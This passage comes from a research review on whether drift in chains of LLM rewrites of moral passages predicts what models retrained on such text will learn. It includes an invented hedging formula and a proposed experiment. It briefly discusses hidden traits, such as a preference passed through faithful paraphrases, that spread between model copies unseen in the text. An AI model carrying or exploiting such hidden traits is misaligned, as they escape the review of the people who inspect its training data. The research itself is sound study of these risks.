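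Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents. Each agent held a view on a contested subject, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, summarized all the agents' views, and the agents then updated their views. On all four subjects, the group finished near one end of the scale.

No model's weights changed in this simulation, since the authority only read the agents' views in its prompt. The simulation is therefore closer to a transmission chain with many participants than to recursive training. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority. In addition, one small model played the agents, and they may agree far more readily than people would.

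The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, which covers a year of conversations by about 167,000 users. Qiu and colleagues picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages and measured how varied they were. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity. Six versions of this analysis all pointed to lower variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = .07).

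These results only weakly support lock-in. The messages show what people asked a chatbot about, and someone can stop asking about religion without changing their beliefs. People may also use a new version differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

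WildChat documents a simpler loop that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People asked OpenAI's models questions, and researchers published the conversations. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned new models on those conversations, the new models picked up the older models' tendency to stay neutral.

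## When a chain result predicts what a trained model will learn

Suppose a chain of moral passages loses most of its hedges and minority positions within a few steps. Anyone who concludes that a later model will hedge less, mention fewer minority positions or judge new cases differently is relying on five premises:

1. The drift comes from the model, and not from the instruction or the scoring.
2. Text like the chain's output makes up a known share of the later model's training corpus.
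3. Training moves the later model in the direction in which the text visibly moved.
4. Selection and post-training keep that shift.
5. The later model resembles the model in the chain.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the premises are more likely to hold for some kinds of moral content than for others. Tone, hedging and the presence of a minority position can be seen directly in a passage. A chain gives the least direct evidence about verdicts on new cases, because a model has to work those out and they aren't in the passage.

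### Is the drift the model's own?

Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one instruction, so their results can't separate the model's tendencies from the effect of asking for "the important parts". Running the same texts under several instructions would help separate them. If hedging fell by 25 points under the original instruction and by 5 points under an instruction to preserve the meaning, 20 points of the fall would depend on the instruction.

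Geng and colleagues tried a version of this with single sentences. Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one fixed prompt, but some sentences still recurred. The same happened when they alternated between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of the tendency to repeat therefore remains when the instruction or even the model changes. In chains of paragraphs, whole paragraphs rarely repeated within 50 steps, though individual sentences often did.

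The starting text mattered too. When GPT-4o-mini sampled at random, longer opening sentences tended to produce more distinct rewordings, with a correlation of 0.64 for literary texts but only 0.23 for film scripts. Results from a single moral essay may therefore be specific to that essay. None of these counts measures whether the moral content changed.

Tone is the best candidate for a drift that comes from the model itself, since toxicity fell quickly to near zero in the chains that Perez and colleagues ran with six models. The loss of minority positions is harder to attribute to the model, because any instruction to shorten a passage forces the model to drop something, and a view that few people hold is an obvious thing to drop. Holding the length constant would rule out that explanation.

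Verdicts are the hardest to attribute. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit and reports that surface edits had little effect on whom models blamed. But changing the point of view shifted the blame systematically, even though it added no moral evidence. The same was true of changing how the model had to answer, such as whether it gave its verdict before or after its explanation.

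Chains can change a text's point of view without anyone asking for it. When Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 rephrase "We begin with a prologue", it wrote "The story commences with a prologue". If a chain did this to someone's account of a broken promise, a model's verdict might change even though the chain had no moral tendency. The finding about surface edits is also in some tension with the earlier result that rewording a dilemma often changed the models' answers. The safest course is to keep the point of view and answer format constant, and to look for a shift across many dilemmas.

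### How much of the corpus the model has rewritten

Even a drift that clearly comes from the model must reach the training data before a trained model can learn it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the share of rewritten text matters.

Suppose that 40% of human moral passages contain a hedge. If a share m of some passages contain one, a model's rewritings of them contain one at the rate

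0.05 + 0.5m

The model keeps half the hedges and adds hedges to another 5% of passages. In a chain, the share of hedged passages falls from 40% to 25%, then to 17.5% and 13.8%, and levels off at 10%, where losses and additions balance.

In the training loop, a share a of each new corpus consists of the model's rewritings of text from the previous round, and the rest is new human text. The learner copies the corpus average, so it hedges at the same rate as its training data. The loop settles where another round would change nothing:

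m = (1 − a)·0.40 + a·(0.05 + 0.5m)

Solving for m gives

m = ((1 − a)·0.40 + 0.05a) / (1 − 0.5a)

| Rewritten share of each corpus | Rate of hedging where the loop settles | Portion of the chain's fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 5% |
| 24% | 36% | 14% |
| 50% | 30% | 33% |
| 90% | 15% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The loop's limit is the chain's end point only when all the training text is model-generated. At any smaller share of model-generated text, new human passages keep pulling the average back. The 24% row matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web in August 2026, although nobody knows the share for moral text. At 24%, the loop reproduces about a seventh of the fall in the chain.

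The effect is small partly because most rewritten text has been through the model only once. At a share of 24%, 76% of the rewritten passages come straight from human originals, and only about 1% have been rewritten more than three times. The first step of a chain is therefore a much better guide than the fiftieth. One round of mixing would bring hedging down to 36.4%, and further rounds would lower it only to 35.9%.

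In Ghafouri and Ferrara's text on data privacy, the three perspectives and the language of balance disappeared mostly within the first 20 steps. Words such as "framework" and "pillars", and words that instruct the reader, increased gradually over all 100. A corpus that a model has rewritten once or twice might therefore lose some of the balance but gain very little of the instructional language.

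The same arithmetic applies to minority positions. In the earlier promise example, 20% of human passages mentioned the minority view and 15% of the model's did, which fits a model that keeps three-quarters of the mentions and adds none. A chain with that rule would end at zero. In the training loop, mentions would settle at 18.5% if the rewritten share were 24%, and at 16% if it were half. So a chain that eliminates a view doesn't imply that trained models will lose it, as long as people keep writing about it. But this calculation ignores sampling error, which could remove a view that appears only a few times.

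Xie and Hu describe the training mixture in the same form, with a weight on model-written text that can change from round to round, and report that a high weight makes collapse happen sooner. The human-written text can change too. Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people begin to write more like the model. If people then hedged in only 30% of their passages, a training loop with half model-written text would settle at 23% hedged passages instead of 30%.

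The formula fails if training changes the rewriting rule. For example, a model trained on less hedged text might also add fewer hedges when it rewrites. We can represent this by replacing the constant 0.05 with 0.125m, where m is the hedging rate in the model's training corpus. The two are equal when m is 40%, the rate in the original model's corpus, so that model's chain still ends at 10%. But the training loop now settles at 29% when half the corpus is model-written, and at zero when all of it is. The chain would not have predicted that hedging disappears, because its model never trained on its own output. When 24% of the corpus is model-written, the two rules give almost the same result.

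### Whether the model learns what visibly changed

The formula also assumes that a model trained on the corpus hedges exactly as often as the corpus does. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They fine-tuned a model on examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss". They then trained the next model on that model's answers to questions about work, health and other personal dilemmas.

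A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points above its level in the first trained model. When every cycle restarted from the original weights, traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

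The exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in runs that began with 24 examples of it but nearly disappeared in runs that began with 26. When one of the runs that had shown growth was repeated ten times with new random seeds, none of the repetitions reproduced it. Copying the average therefore looks like a fair approximation for fresh retraining with enough data. With little data, a trained model is more likely to lose a trait than to exaggerate it.

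Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used preference training. They trained each model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, and continued from the latest weights. In some runs the traits became extreme, though the answers remained mostly coherent. Restarting from the original weights removed nearly all of the growth. Preference training keeps pushing the model away from the original, so its traits can become stronger than they are in the text it learns from.

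Ren and colleagues claim that bias amplification is inevitable as long as a model keeps learning from its own samples, whether by Bayesian updating, distillation or imitation. The supervised runs are evidence against such a general claim. Ren and colleagues assume that each learner settles on the likeliest hypothesis, but there is no reason to expect a model that copies frequencies to magnify them. Their own experiment, in which answers kept getting longer, used continued preference training, and Roe and colleagues also found amplification with that kind of training. The evidence from Roe and colleagues is limited too, because they used only 12 test questions per trait, small datasets and deliberately planted traits.

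Some researchers assume, without testing it, that reading text affects a model much as training on it does. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated the web with a pool of posts about cryptocurrencies, starting with 20 written by people. Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models read a random half of the pool, predicted Bitcoin's future in one sentence and added their answers. Over 60 rounds, a measure of how much the three models' average answers differed fell from over 20 to about 5.

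Wang and colleagues use retrieval as a substitute for training because it takes less compute, citing studies in which it performed as well as fine-tuning on particular tasks. But equal performance on a task doesn't show that the two change a model's opinions in the same way. No weights changed in the simulation, so a fresh pool of human posts would restore the models' original disagreement.

For moral text, this premise is safest for tone, because next-token prediction directly rewards a model for matching the style of its training data. It is less safe for hedging, because models trained on articles full of warnings still came to accept the false claims in them. Removing hedges from a corpus might therefore change how a model writes without changing how sure it is. A trained model should express minority positions about as often as they appear in the corpus, unless they are so rare that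 chance removes them.

The visible text is least useful for predicting a trained model's verdicts on new cases. A model can learn to write essays for the strict view of promises and still not apply that view. Training can also change a model when the text has not visibly changed, as it did when faithful paraphrases passed on a fondness for dolphins. A chain's drift is more likely to carry over to verdicts if the passages work through cases and say what the person should do.

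### What survives selection and post-training

Developers don't train on everything a model writes. *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents and trained on 40 of them, continuing from its latest weights. Mitchell chose the 40 at random in one condition and kept those with the shortest repeated stretches in another. To measure repetition, he checked at each word how long a run of words starting there had appeared earlier in the document.

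After six generations, the documents from the second condition had a 30% larger vocabulary and 42% more distinct three-word sequences than those from the first. Choosing documents by how uncertain the model was about each next token did not significantly increase either measure. After one round of training, that uncertainty hardly varied between documents, so ranking them by it produced mostly noise.

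The successful filter made each document more varied, but the documents overlapped slightly more with one another. With moral text, a filter like this could leave a corpus of lively, varied essays that all take the same position. Like the quality filter that Guo and colleagues used, it doesn't select for a range of opinions, so a minority position would survive only by chance.

A shift in tone is the least likely to survive post-training, because every example answer has a tone and post-training therefore acts on it thousands of times. Roe and colleagues warn that developers who keep training on user feedback should watch for traits that raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Raters might therefore restore hedges that a chain had removed.

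Minority views on obscure questions and verdicts on unusual cases are more likely to stay lost, because the example answers used in post-training may never cover them. Developers are more likely to check verdicts on well-known controversies. This is an inference from how post-training works, and the direct evidence is mixed. The effect of documents about good AI conduct lasted through post-training, but most of the effect of documents about compassion for animals faded.

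### How similar the later model has to be

For a chain result to predict what a later model will learn, that model has to learn from the text in the corpus, but it needs to rewrite text as the chain's model did only if it also writes part of the next corpus. Whether the two models rewrite text similarly therefore matters less for predicting the effect of one round of training than for predicting the effect of ten.

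A different model may be an acceptable stand-in for predicting tone, because models from several developers all moved towards low toxicity. Little is known about minority positions, since Ghafouri and Ferrara tested only one model and another might treat a third perspective as essential. Zhang and colleagues found that 106 models clustered tightly on familiar moral questions, which suggests that one current model's verdicts are a reasonable guide to another's. This clustering is weaker evidence about a model two years from now, trained under a different set of written rules.

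Traits that readers can't see in the text are an exception, since they pass mainly between copies of the same model. A prediction about such a trait may hold for a developer who trains a copy of the model that wrote the text but fail for one who trains a different model on it.

### Four combinations of drift

The results of chains and training can agree or disagree in four ways. The cases below come from different texts and models, so they show that each combination is plausible but not how common it is.

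| | Training drifts | Training doesn't drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain drifts** | Text loses variety under both rephrasing and fine-tuning | Hedges vanish from a chain, but a corpus with a small synthetic share hardly changes |
| **Chain doesn't drift** | Faithful paraphrases pass on a hidden preference | An emotional tone survives both relaying and retraining |

The top-left case comes from Mitchell, who also ran a rephrasing chain. His measure of variety fell in both the chain and training, but for different reasons. Rephrasing made the documents statistically alike, while fine-tuning made individual documents repetitive. After six generations of fine-tuning, one essay about the kindness of strangers ended with two near-identical paragraphs that alternated about eight more times. The chain would have correctly predicted the loss of variety but not this repetition. Mitchell doesn't name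 the model or texts used in the rephrasing chain, so the sizes of the two declines can't be compared.

A chain can drift even when recursive training doesn't, because new human text in the training data dilutes the change. Hedges vanished almost at once from the news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara passed through a chain, but the tweets in the training experiments by Kovač and colleagues hardly changed when one new post in 16 was synthetic. In the invented hedging loop, a synthetic share of one in 16 would lower the hedging rate only from 40% to 39%.

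The opposite mismatch, in which a chain stays stable but a model trained on the text learns something the chain didn't show, is more worrying because a stable chain is reassuring. One case is the fondness for dolphins that passed through faithful paraphrases. Another could be an essay that rejects a cruel view, if a chain preserved the rejection but a model trained on the text absorbed the view.

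In the remaining case, neither process drifts. Nearly all the anxious posts kept their tone through a hundred relays under one instruction. When Roe and colleagues retrained models from the original weights with enough data, the models kept their effusive tone.

### A matched experiment

No published study seems to have run a transmission chain and recursive training on the same texts. Mitchell comes closest. Ren and colleagues also studied both processes, but they ran the chains on puzzles and acronyms and the training on answers to users' requests, with different models for each.

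A proper comparison would start with perhaps 2,000 human-written passages about moral questions, in which annotators had marked the hedges, the minority positions and any verdicts. It would use the same open-weight model for all generation and training, under four conditions.

| Condition | Training data | Starting weights in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | The original weights, which never change |
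| Fresh retraining | The latest rewritings | The original weights |
| Continued training | The latest rewritings | The previous generation's weights |
| Human-text control | The original passages every time | One version for each kind of training |

In the first three conditions, the current model would rewrite the latest version of every passage under the same instruction. If the text after five generations of fresh retraining differed from the text after five steps of the chain, training would have changed the rewriting rule, and the corpus-share formula would no longer hold. Any further difference between fresh and continued training would come from changes that build up in the weights. The control would show how much of any change comes just from fine-tuning on moral passages.

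The researchers would repeat the training conditions with human passages making up half and three-quarters of each corpus, and would rerun the chain with several instructions. They would also train a copy of the original model once on text from each step of the chain. This last experiment is the most direct test of the inference, because it measures what a model learns from the chain's own text.

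Every model would then answer dilemmas that appear in none of the passages, such as the one about the friend's car and the neighbour who needs to go to hospital. The point of view and answer format would stay fixed. Annotators who didn't know which model had written an answer would record its hedges, any minority position and the verdict. The unchanged model would answer twice, once with the chain's passages in its prompt and once without, so that the effect of prompting could be compared with the effect of training.

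The researchers should write down their predictions first. They could measure the rewriting rule in the chain, then use the formula and the known share of rewritten text to calculate how often the trained model should hedge. With the invented rule and half the text rewritten, the predicted rate is 30%. A result near 40% would mean the model had not learned the change, and one far below 30% would mean training had altered the rule or exaggerated the trend.

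The experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a hedging rate of 36% from one of 40% takes about 2,300 independent answers from each model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If post-training halved the difference, it would take more than 9,000 from each. Each condition would also need perhaps ten training runs, given how often Roe and colleagues saw a result disappear with a new random seed.

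To test retention, the researchers could give all the trained models the same post-training and ask the dilemmas again. They could also train an unrelated model on the same rewritings. If the copy's verdicts shifted but the unrelated model's did not, and annotators found no change in the passages, the cause would probably be a trace that only copies of the writing model can learn. In that case, no method of scoring the chain's text for meaning would have predicted the shift.
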